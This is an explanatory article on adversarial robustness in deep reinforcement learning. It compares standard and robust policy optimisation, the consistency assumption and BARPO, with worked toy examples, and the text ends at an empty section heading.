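# Varying adversary strength during training to reconcile standard and robust policy optimisation in deep reinforcement learning

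## What are standard and robust policy optimisation, and what makes an adversary strong or weak?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and train large language models. These agents tend to be brittle. A change in the sensor readings too small for a person to notice can make a simulated walking robot fall over or run backwards.

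One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second program, the adversary, interferes with the agent while it learns. Agents trained against the most damaging adversary usually perform better under attack, but they often get far less reward without an attack. Several methods are designed to avoid this loss by weakening the training adversary, giving it a different goal, or raising its strength gradually. The aim is to reconcile standard policy optimisation (SPO), which maximises expected reward with no adversary present, with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which maximises expected reward against the most damaging adversary.

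### The problem without an adversary

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, which for a walking robot means its joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques. The environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities, the transition dynamics. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value function is the reward it can expect from a given starting state:

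$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big], \qquad \text{starting from } s_0 = s$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$.

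When the policy is a neural network, training usually follows the policy gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that increases expected reward, estimated from sampled episodes. Much of the robustness research builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO gathers a batch of experience, takes several gradient steps on it, and clips the objective to remove the incentive to move the action probabilities far from those of the policy that gathered the batch.

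### An adversary between the sensors and the policy

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of this problem under attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The agent samples its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from $s$. In the paper's example, a car with a GPS error hits a wall because its policy steers as if the car were somewhere else.

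An adversary with no limits could make the problem trivial, so $\nu(s)$ has to lie in a permitted set $B(s)$. In most experiments this is every observation whose individual numbers each lie within $\epsilon$ of the true ones; $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Writing $\pi \circ \nu$ for the policy as it behaves under attack, the two objectives are

$$\text{SPO:}\quad \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s) \qquad\qquad \text{ARPO:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu} V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

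In ARPO, the inner minimum holds the policy fixed and finds the strongest adversary for it, written $\nu^*(\pi)$, so the strongest adversary changes with the policy. SPO is the special case in which the adversary leaves every observation unchanged, as Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced the bilevel method BARPO. Whether the two objectives share a best policy depends on which perturbations $B(s)$ allows.

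Finding $\nu^*(\pi)$ is a reinforcement-learning problem. When the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and the environment together form a Markov decision process for the adversary, whose actions are false observations and whose reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrated this on a small grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1. The adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by only one cell, but it repeatedly sent an agent that normally reached the goal into a trap. The policy was a lookup table, so the fragility of neural networks cannot explain the failure.

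### Observations, actions and dynamics are different targets

An adversary can attack more than the agent's sensors. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, provides separate "disruptors" for the agent's observations, the actions it tries to take, and the environment itself. Observation attacks are among the most studied, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), while *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes robustness to action attacks as less explored.

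*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two ways an adversary can interfere with an agent's actions. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$, like an occasional push. In the second, the environment executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar{a}$, like a constant force.

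Attacks on the dynamics change how the environment responds to the agent. The classical version, the robust Markov decision process, takes the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or a floor's friction. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes later variants that add forces to the dynamics or alter physical parameters from one episode to the next. A related attack changes only the starting state. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) put stray onions and dishes on the counters of a simulated kitchen before the episode began, and this alone sharply cut the rewards of common agents.

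Attacks on actions or dynamics pose a different problem from attacks on observations because they leave the agent with different information. If the adversary is fixed, an agent facing an attack on actions or dynamics still sees the true state, so it has another ordinary Markov decision process to solve, with altered rules. Under an observation attack, the agent no longer knows the state, and past observations can help it infer the state. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that policies with a memory could be more robust than policies without one. The form of the best policy also differs. Tessler and colleagues proved that their replaced-action problem is a special case of the robust Markov decision process and always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas their blended-action problem can require randomising.

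An agent can also do more to protect itself from attacks on its observations than from attacks on its actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that both kinds of attack amount to replacing the agent's policy with another one. But an observation attack can only substitute behaviour the policy would show at some permitted false state, so it has no effect if the policy behaves the same way across all of $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the value lost to the strongest such adversary is at most a constant times the largest gap between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. Behaving similarly across $B(s)$ doesn't help against an adversary that changes the actions directly. A training method that works for one target therefore may not work for another, and BARPO, like the methods it is compared with,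 deals with attacks on observations.

### How researchers measure robustness

To test a policy, researchers freeze it and run it with and without attacks. The natural return is what it earns with no attack. The robust return is what it earns under a stated attack, and the worst-case return is the lowest over the attacks tried.

Li and colleagues use six attacks on observations. The table shows the return that policies trained with ordinary PPO earned under each attack on two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, Hopper (a one-legged robot, $\epsilon = 0.075$) and Ant (a four-legged robot, $\epsilon = 0.15$). KL divergence, in the MAD row, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

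| Attack | How it picks the false observation | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3081 | 5381 |
| Random | Adds uniform random noise within the budget. | 2923 | 5329 |
| Critic-based | Follows the gradient of an action-value function towards an observation that triggers a low-value action. | 2035 | 4696 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | Seeks the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. | 1763 | 1768 |
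| Robust Sarsa (RS) | Learns a new, deliberately smooth action-value function for the frozen policy, then runs the critic-based attack with it. | 756 | 1097 |
| SA-RL | Trains an adversary by reinforcement learning on the negative of the agent's reward. | 79 | −1398 |
| PA-AD | Trains a "director" to choose which way to push the action probabilities, then computes an observation that pushes them there. | 823 | −3107 |

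The robustness ratio expresses the damage as a share of natural return. For the Hopper policy the worst attack is SA-RL, so the ratio is

$$\frac{79 - 3081}{3081} = -0.974$$

The policy loses 97% of its reward. A ratio of zero means no loss, and the ratio can fall below −1 when an attack makes the return negative, as it does for the Ant policy, which scores −1.577.

The worst-case figure reflects only the strongest attack anyone ran, so the true worst case may be lower than any number in the table. SA-RL and PA-AD would each find the strongest adversary if their training were perfect, yet SA-RL did far more harm on Hopper and PA-AD did far more on Ant. In each case at least one of them, and possibly both, failed to find it.

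The second is that a policy can get a good ratio because its natural return is low. On Ant, Li and colleagues report that the ARPO policy earned 1709 without attack and 1648 at worst, a loss of under 4%. WocaR-PPO, a rival method that trains on an estimate of the worst-case value, earned 4069 and 1830, a loss of 55%. ARPO has a much better ratio, although WocaR-PPO earned more in both conditions. The formula also gives misleading values when natural return is negative. On the robot-arm task Reacher, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 a fall from −4.37 to −27.87, which gives a ratio of about +5.4. It is safer to read the ratio alongside the two returns.

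### Four ways to make an adversary weaker

The **budget** $\epsilon$ limits how far an adversary can shift each number in the agent's observation. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can turn a reading of 0.40 into anything from 0.35 to 0.45; with $\epsilon = 0.01$, only into something from 0.39 to 0.41. It can shift every number at once, and Walker2d, a two-legged MuJoCo robot, has 17 of them. At $\epsilon = 0$, ARPO becomes SPO. The same budget does more harm in some situations than in others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open country an agent can recover even if the adversary wipes out nearly all of its observation, but on the bridge the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains.

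An adversary's strength depends partly on how often it attacks. If it attacks at each step with probability $q$, an episode of 1,000 steps has about 100 attacked steps when $q = 0.1$ and 1,000 when $q = 1$. Gu and colleagues tested frequency on Ant, using a large language model to produce the false observations, and found that attacks every 100 steps did more damage to a PPO agent than attacks every 500 steps.

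**An adversary is stronger when it optimises better.** The critic-based and RS attacks both look for an observation that triggers a low-value action, but RS uses a better estimate of value, which lowered the return on Hopper from 2035 to 756 with the same budget. An adversary is also stronger if it plans ahead. Sun and colleagues call an attack myopic if it only spoils the current action, and contrast it with one that leads the agent step by step into a trap. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar difference in 2021 on Ant and on HalfCheetah, another MuJoCo robot. The RS attack made the agents stop moving, while the learned SA-RL attack made them run the wrong way and collect large negative rewards. During training, a researcher can make the adversary optimise less well by giving it fewer gradient steps or a cruder estimate of value.

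**What the adversary optimises.** An adversary can use its full budget with great skill and still do little harm, if harm is not its goal. Take a car approaching an obstacle. Passing on the left or on the right is equally good, and going straight costs 100 points. The policy goes left with probability 0.90, right with 0.05 and straight with 0.05. Say the budget permits two false observations:

- The first changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The KL divergence is about 2.46, and the expected loss is zero.
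- The second changes them to 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The KL divergence is only about 0.27, but the expected loss is 30 points.

An adversary that minimises return picks the second, while one that maximises the change in behaviour picks the first, which only makes the car pass on the other side. BARPO makes this kind of substitution.

### A curriculum is different from a weaker adversary

A researcher can keep any of these four fixed or change it during training. An adversary-strength curriculum is a rule for changing it, either set in advance or based on the agent's performance. Constant weakening means using a lower setting throughout training.

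Suppose the trained policy will face attacks at $\epsilon = 0.075$. A curriculum might raise the attack budget linearly from 0 to 0.075 during training, while constant weakening might hold it at 0.0375. Both schedules have the same average budget, half of what an agent trained at full strength would face. If the curriculum agent outperforms the full-strength agent, the reason may be the order from weak to strong, or it may be that the attacks were weaker on average. Comparing the curriculum agent with the constant agent only partly separates these explanations, because the constant agent never faces a budget above 0.0375. A cleaner control would train an agent on the same budgets as the curriculum, in shuffled order.

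Weakening the adversary by a fixed amount throughout training does not guarantee success. In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper with a critic-based attack active on either all training steps or half of them. Halving the attack frequency raised the natural return only from about 6 to 174, compared with 3168 for an agent trained with no attack.

The harm an adversary does can also change during training while its settings stay fixed. The strongest adversary depends on the policy, and a policy that has just begun to learn earns little reward for an attack to remove. As the policy improves, the same $\epsilon$ can start to reduce its reward by thousands of points. A fixed budget may therefore act a little like a rising one, which makes the effect of a deliberate schedule harder to isolate.

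An adversary's strength can also vary with the agent's state rather than over the course of training. Schott and colleagues separate an attack's direction from its size. In each state, they choose the size so that the agent can still achieve the best worst-case return plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between that and the best unattacked return. If those returns are 20 and 100 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent must still be able to achieve at least 44. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, this method did better than training with attacks of fixed or random size. The agents trained with random sizes also met varied attacks in no particular order, so variety alone does not explain the gain. Because attack size depends on the agent's state and not on training progress, the result is evidence for matching attacks to what the agent can survive rather than for moving from weak attacks to strong ones.

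BARPO falls on the constant side of this distinction. Li and colleagues describe it as modulating adversary strength, but it does this by giving the adversary a different goal, which stays fixed throughout training.

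## Do the standard and robust objectives share a best policy at every adversary strength?

The standard and robust objectives share a best policy as long as no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. If the adversary can disguise a state as one where a different action is best, the two objectives can have different best policies. The robust objective may then have no policy that is best in every state, as Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 with a three-state example.

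### Three states and no best policy

The states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move to the next. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving from $S_1$ or staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always picks the rewarded action gets a discounted return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from any starting state.

Now let the adversary replace any state with any other. When this agent is in $S_1$, the adversary shows it $S_2$, and it stays and earns nothing. When it is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary shows it $S_1$, and it moves on and earns nothing. Its return falls from 100 to 0. Other policies do better against the strongest adversary:

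| Policy | Return from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore their observations, so false ones have no effect on them. Of the eight deterministic policies, all except "always stay" and "always move on" score 0 in every state, because the adversary can always show the state that triggers the wrong action. No deterministic policy therefore matches the coin flip in all three states. By contrast, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one.

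Even when policies can act randomly, none is best from every state. A policy that is best from $S_2$ has to earn 100 there, so it must always stay, whatever it observes, because the adversary would show it any observation that gave it some chance of moving. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from $S_1$, where the coin flip earns 50. Zhang and colleagues concluded that "best in every state" is probably the wrong definition of optimality for this problem, and suggested looking for another definition or using policies with memory.

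If the objective instead averages over starting states, as practical training objectives do, a best policy exists in the ring. When the three starts are equally likely, "always stay" averages 66.7 under the strongest adversary. No memoryless policy does better, because the adversary can show the same state at every step, and a policy that stays with probability $p$ when it sees that state then averages $100(1+p)/3$, which is at most 66.7. The objectives still conflict, since the best standard policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while the best robust policy earns 66.7 in both conditions.

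### When the adversary cannot change the best action

All the damage in the ring comes from confusing $S_1$ with the other two states. Suppose the adversary can only swap $S_2$ and $S_3$. The best standard policy chooses to stay in both states, so the swap doesn't change its actions and it still earns 100.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, built a general theory on cases like this. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest return an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $A^*(s)$ for the set of actions with the highest $Q^*$ in that state. The "intrinsic neighbourhood" of $s$ contains the permitted false observations that have the same best action, or the same set of tied best actions, as $s$ itself:

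$$B^*(s) = \{\, \hat{s} \in B(s) : A^*(\hat{s}) = A^*(s) \,\}$$

Their consistency assumption is that $B(s) = B^*(s)$ in every state, so every permitted perturbation is harmless in this sense. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later built this assumption into the model in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. Their intrinsic SA-MDP (ISA-MDP) is an SA-MDP whose adversary may only choose from $B^*(s)$. This is mostly a change of presentation. A real attacker need not keep to $B^*(s)$, so results about the ISA-MDP apply to a real attack only where $B(s)$ and $B^*(s)$ coincide.

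The main theorem is that in an ISA-MDP the ordinary optimal policy $\pi^*$, which picks an action with the highest $Q^*$, is also the best policy against its strongest adversary. It is best in every state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well afterwards. Li and colleagues replace "acting well" with "acting on the worst permitted false observation":

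$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s')} Q\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat{s},a')\right)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the true next state and $\hat{s}$ is what the agent sees. If we substitute $Q^*$ into the right-hand side, then under the assumption every $\hat{s}$ leads to an action that is optimal in $s'$. The minimum is then over equal values, so the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation and $Q^*$ solves both.

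This departed from earlier work. Zhang and colleagues' result had suggested that reward and robustness might conflict, and later methods mostly looked for a compromise. If the assumption holds, some policy achieves both without a compromise, and the remaining problem is to find it.

### How often the assumption fails

A small problem from the 2025 paper shows how a larger budget can break the assumption. The state is a position $s$ between −1 and 1. With the paper's scale factor set to 1, the reward is $s$ for moving right and $-s$ for moving left. The best action is therefore right when $s$ is positive and left when it is negative, which puts the decision boundary at 0. Suppose each move covers 0.01, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the agent starts at 0.04 or −0.04 with equal chance. Without an attack, the best policy moves to the nearer end and gets a discounted return of about 65.3.

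- With $\epsilon = 0.03$, an agent at 0.04 sees something between 0.01 and 0.07. It always moves right, away from the boundary, and loses nothing.
- With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it can see anything from −0.01 to 0.09. The adversary shows it a negative number, it moves left, and the adversary keeps it shuttling around 0 with a total return just below zero.

At the larger budget, no memoryless policy can earn the full 65.3 from both starts, because an observation of 0 could come from either start and any move is wrong for one of them. A policy that always moves right is unaffected by the adversary and averages about 62.7. The robust objective now favours this policy over the ordinary optimum, though its natural return is only about 4% lower.

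Li and colleagues argue that such exceptions are rare. In the 2025 paper they prove that every state where the assumption fails lies within $\epsilon$ of either a state where several actions tie for best or a point where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes. They consider ties nearly absent from complex tasks, and they expect jumps to be rare in control tasks because physical laws tend to make $Q^*$ smooth. They conclude that the exceptional states have a volume of order $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state space, and that the ISA-MDP applies wherever the SA-MDP does.

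The theorem is sound, but the estimate of $\epsilon^d$ is too optimistic for most tasks. The appendix of the 2024 paper derives it by assuming a smooth $Q^*$ with finitely many tied states. This assumption is reasonable in one dimension, as with the single tie at 0 above, but in two or more dimensions a finite set of points cannot separate one region from another. If $Q^*$ is continuous and the best action is "left" in one region and "right" in the next, a surface of ties must run between them. With only finitely many ties, a single action would be best almost everywhere.

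A Walker2d state has 17 numbers. If each is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the states within $\epsilon$ of a single tied point in the interior fill $10^{-17}$ of the space. The states within $\epsilon$ of one flat boundary across the middle fill 10% of it, regardless of the number of dimensions.

There is, however, a better defence than the one the paper gives. Near a smooth boundary the two actions are almost equally good, so a single wrong move does little harm, whatever the volume of states near the boundary. In the example above, one wrong move at 0.04 loses about 1.3 points out of 65.3. If attacks are rare, crossing a boundary hardly matters, but the damage builds up when the adversary can keep the agent near the boundary and cause a wrong move at every step.

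Experiments also give some support. Li and colleagues trained agents with their own method on four Atari games and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful perturbation in repeated small steps. The reward curves with and without the attack nearly overlapped, which is good evidence that one policy can do well in both conditions in those games, at least against that attack. The result may not hold for robots. Two game screens that call for different moves usually differ by far more than the perturbation budget in at least a few pixels, so a slightly altered screen still shows the same situation, whereas a joint angle shifted by 0.05 is another angle the robot might have.

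The robot tasks raise a second difficulty, because the theory assumes a finite set of actions, but motor torques vary continuously. Suppose the best steering correction is $a = -2s$, where $s$ is the distance from the centre of a lane. Every change in $s$ changes the best action, so $B^*(s)$ contains only $s$ and the ISA-MDP allows no attack. The loss from an attack may still be small. If the reward per step is $1-(a+2s)^2$, a shift of 0.05 in the observed $s$ lowers it by 0.01, or 1% of the maximum. But this supports only an approximate version of the theorem, and it depends on small errors staying small, which can't be relied on for a robot balancing on one leg. BARPO's experiments all use continuous actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the BARPO paper that strict consistency may not hold in some settings.

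### Why a weaker adversary keeps the same optimum

Where the assumption does hold, it has a useful consequence for anyone who wants to vary adversary strength during training. The BARPO paper sets up a general family of objectives:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi\circ\nu^{\diamond}(\pi)}(\mu_0) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \nu^{\diamond}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\nu}\, G(\pi,\nu)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $G$ is the adversary's goal. This is ARPO if $G$ is the negative of the agent's return, and SPO if the adversary leaves every observation unchanged. Li and colleagues state that within the ISA-MDP every member of the family has the same optimal robust policy.

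For any policy $\pi$ and any permitted adversary $\nu$, the combination $\pi\circ\nu$ maps true states to action probabilities, so it is itself a policy for the original environment. No policy in that environment can earn more than the optimal value $V^*$, so $V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \le V^*(s)$. This bound holds even if the adversary accidentally improves the policy.

Now take the ordinary optimal policy $\pi^*$. Permitted perturbations leave the set of best actions unchanged, so $\pi^*$ still takes an optimal action in every state and loses nothing. Putting the two facts together, for every $\pi$, every permitted $\nu$ and every $s$,

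$$V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\ \le\ V^*(s)\ =\ V^{\pi^*\circ\nu}(s)$$

No policy can score above $V^*(\mu_0)$ on the bilevel objective, and $\pi^*$ reaches this bound, so $\pi^*$ is a maximiser for any adversary goal $G$.

The argument holds however the adversary chooses its false observations. The adversary can have a small budget, attack one step in ten, optimise badly, or maximise the change in the agent's behaviour, as BARPO's does. It can also change during training. A schedule that raises the budget from 0 to 0.075 gives the agent a new objective at every stage, but $\pi^*$ is a best policy for all of them, provided the assumption holds at 0.075. The argument does not show whether gradient training reaches $\pi^*$.

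### A shared optimum can have fragile company

The argument shows that $\pi^*$ is *a* maximiser. There may be others, and some of them may be fragile.

Consider strongest adversaries with two budgets, $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$. Every false observation available at $\epsilon_1$ is also available at $\epsilon_2$. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the set of policies that still earn the full $V^*(\mu_0)$ under the strongest adversary with budget $\epsilon$. Then

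$$R(\epsilon_2) \subseteq R(\epsilon_1)$$

Any policy that loses no return at the larger budget also loses none at the smaller one, but the reverse is not always true. For example, a machine might have a dial that always reads 0, with "hold" always giving a reward of 1 and "jump" a reward of 0. One policy holds at every reading, while a second holds only when the reading is within 0.1 of 0 and jumps otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both have a return of 100 without an attack and at $\epsilon = 0.05$. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the adversary shows the second policy a reading of 0.15 at every step, which reduces that policy's return to 0.

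This example satisfies the consistency assumption, since "hold" is the best action at every reading. The second policy fails because it acts badly at readings that never truly occur. A policy that chose an optimal action in every state, visited or not, would be safe from every perturbation the assumption allows. But training usually scores a policy by its return from the starting states, which doesn't depend on what it does in states it never visits. An attack can show the agent those states as false observations, and a larger budget reaches more of them. The final strength of the training adversary therefore matters even when $\pi^*$ is optimal at every strength, because training only at $\epsilon = 0.05$ does not favour the first policy over the second.

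Changing the adversary's goal can leave the same kind of gap at full budget. In the earlier example, a car can pass an obstacle safely on either side but loses 100 points if it goes straight. Suppose its policy always goes left when it sees the true state, and the adversary can show it one of two false observations. The first makes the car go right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The second makes it go left with probability 0.6 and straight with probability 0.4. The KL divergences are about 2.3 and 0.5, so an adversary that maximises the change in behaviour picks the first, which is harmless. The policy therefore gets a perfect score on BARPO's objective, even though the strongest adversary would make it lose 40 points on average.

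A trained network will at best come close to $\pi^*$, and Li and colleagues prove that being close on average is not enough for robustness. In their problem on the line from −1 to 1, an estimate of $Q^*$ can have an arbitrarily small average error and lead to the wrong action in only a tiny fraction of states, while almost every state is within $\epsilon$ of one of them. For example, a policy might be correct except in 20 intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.1 apart. These intervals cover only 0.1% of the line, so the policy does very well without an attack, but with $\epsilon = 0.05$ every position is within $\epsilon$ of one. If the error in $Q^*$ is instead small at every state and action, the vulnerable states are confined to a narrow band around the true boundary at 0. Li and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary training so often produces fragile agents, even though the policy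 it is meant to approximate is robust.

The proof no longer applies if the network cannot represent $\pi^*$, because no available policy then achieves the optimal value. Suppose the best two policies a small network can represent differ in robustness. The first earns 98 without an attack and 40 under the strongest attack, while the second earns 90 and 85. The first is better under SPO and the second under ARPO. Although the environment has a policy that is best for both objectives, the network cannot represent it, so the choice between these two policies can depend on the strength of the training adversary.

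### Attacks on the dynamics move the best policy

The proof also relies on the adversary changing only the agent's observations. If the adversary changes the dynamics instead, the agent accurately observes an environment that is itself different. The policy that was optimal in the original environment can then earn less reward even if it takes the same actions, and another policy may be better.

Imagine a robot choosing between two routes. A short path along a cliff pays 10, but falling off costs 100. A long path inland always pays 6. The adversary can push the robot off the cliff path with probability at most $q$, so the cliff path is worth $10 - 100q$ in the worst case:

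| Adversary's limit $q$ | Cliff path | Inland path | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Cliff |
| 0.02 | 8 | 6 | Cliff |
| 0.06 | 4 | 6 | Inland |

The best route changes at $q = 0.04$, and the best policy can change in the same way when an adversary replaces some of the agent's actions. A policy can remain the best over a range of strengths, as the cliff path does up to 0.04, although its worst-case return falls as the adversary gets stronger. In general, no single policy is best at every strength. Weakening this kind of adversary can therefore change which policy the agent should learn. A robot trained only at $q = 0.02$ should learn to take the cliff path, which is the wrong choice if it will later face $q = 0.06$. A curriculum for such attacks has to end at the strength the agent will face, and the agent may have to abandon a policy that was optimal earlier in training.

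## Why does training against the strongest adversary end in low-return policies?

SPO and ARPO have the same best policy when no permitted perturbation changes the best action, yet in experiments ARPO usually ends with far less reward. Li and colleagues argue that ARPO gets stuck before reaching that policy. Training changes a policy in small steps, and a poor but robust policy may have to become fragile before it can become good. The strongest adversary lowers the returns of these fragile intermediate policies so much that training moves back towards the poor but robust one.

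### Where gradient training stops

A policy-gradient method stops improving at a stationary policy, where the gradient is zero. With $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network and $\mu_0$ for the distribution of starting states, the condition under each objective is

$$\text{SPO:}\quad \nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu_0) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{ARPO:}\quad \nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu^*(\pi_\theta)}(\mu_0) = 0$$

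Li and colleagues also require that the return not curve upwards in any direction. A policy can be stationary under one objective but not the other.

Their convergence theorem covers ARPO with an adversary that solves its own problem only approximately. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the return under the strongest adversary after $k$ policy updates. Over $K$ updates,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_k\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\Delta L/K} \;+\; 2M^2\delta/\mu$$

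The left side is the average squared size of the gradient during training. On the right, $\Delta$ is the gap between the best robust return and the starting policy's, $\sigma$ measures sampling noise, and $L$ and $M$ limit how quickly the gradients can change. $\delta$ is the adversary's error, and $\mu$ measures the curvature of its optimisation problem. With 100 times as many updates, the first term becomes ten times smaller. The second term doesn't depend on how long training lasts and shrinks only if the adversary gets closer to the strongest one.

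Li and colleagues read too much into the theorem when they conclude that ARPO approaches a stationary policy instead of the best robust policy. The theorem gives an upper limit on the gradient, which the best policy would also satisfy, so a poor outcome is possible but doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also leaves out curvature, so training could end at a saddle point, where some small change to the policy would still improve it. And SPO converges at the same $K^{-1/2}$ rate, so the theorem cannot explain why ARPO earns lower returns than SPO.

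### The assumptions behind the theorem

The proof assumes that the sampled gradients are bounded and change smoothly, that their noise has limited variance, and that the states the agent visits change smoothly with the policy. The most demanding assumption is that the adversary's problem is locally strongly convex, meaning that the quantity the adversary minimises is bowl-shaped over the permitted false observations, with a single lowest point. The proof uses this to ensure that a small change in the policy changes the strongest attack only slightly.

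Even a simple policy can violate it. Suppose the agent draws its action from a bell curve centred on the number it observes, with a standard deviation of 1. The true number is 0, the sampled action is 0, and the estimated return after it is positive. In the proof, the adversary minimises that return estimate times the log-probability of the action, which varies with the shift $\vartheta$ as $-\vartheta^2/2$. This product is highest at zero shift and falls equally on both sides, so shifts of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are equally damaging, and a tiny change in the policy can make the strongest attack jump from one to the other.

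Li and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness and strong convexity assumed in their convergence proof may not strictly hold for deep networks. They respond that earlier work on adversarial robustness makes the same assumptions, that weaker conditions could replace them, and that the proof plays only a supporting role in their argument. The last point is fair, because their explanation for ARPO's low returns rests on a small example that they analyse separately. But they list the weaker conditions without redoing the proof under them, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the networks in their experiments.

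### A problem with two states

The example has two states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. Li and colleagues took its rewards and transitions from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2019), a study of the geometry of value functions.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of $s_1$ next | Chance of $s_2$ next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | −0.45 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
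| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

$s_2$ is the better state for the agent. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ gives 0.35 less reward than $a_2$ but has a 30% chance of moving the agent to $s_2$, compared with 1% for $a_2$. In $s_2$, both actions give the same reward, but $a_1$ usually keeps the agent there and $a_2$ almost always returns it to $s_1$. The best policy is therefore to choose $a_1$ in both states.

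The adversary can make either state look like the other, but $a_1$ is the best action in both, so the two objectives have the same optimal policy. The next table gives the discounted return of each deterministic policy, averaged over the two starting states.

| Action in $s_1$ | Action in $s_2$ | No attack | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| $a_2$ | $a_1$ | 0.22 | −2.09 |
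| $a_2$ | $a_2$ | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Suppose training starts near "always $a_2$". Without an attack, the agent can switch to $a_1$ first in $s_2$ and then in $s_1$, and its return rises throughout, from −0.65 to 0.22 after the first switch and 1.03 after the second.

The strongest adversary blocks this route. Once the agent behaves differently in the two states, the adversary can swap them, so that the agent incurs the penalty for $a_1$ in $s_1$ and then leaves $s_2$ at once. Under this attack, the halfway policy earns −2.09. Even a small move towards that policy, choosing $a_1$ in $s_2$ with probability 0.1, lowers the return under attack to −0.82, although it raises the return without an attack to −0.62.

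### The dip between the two policies

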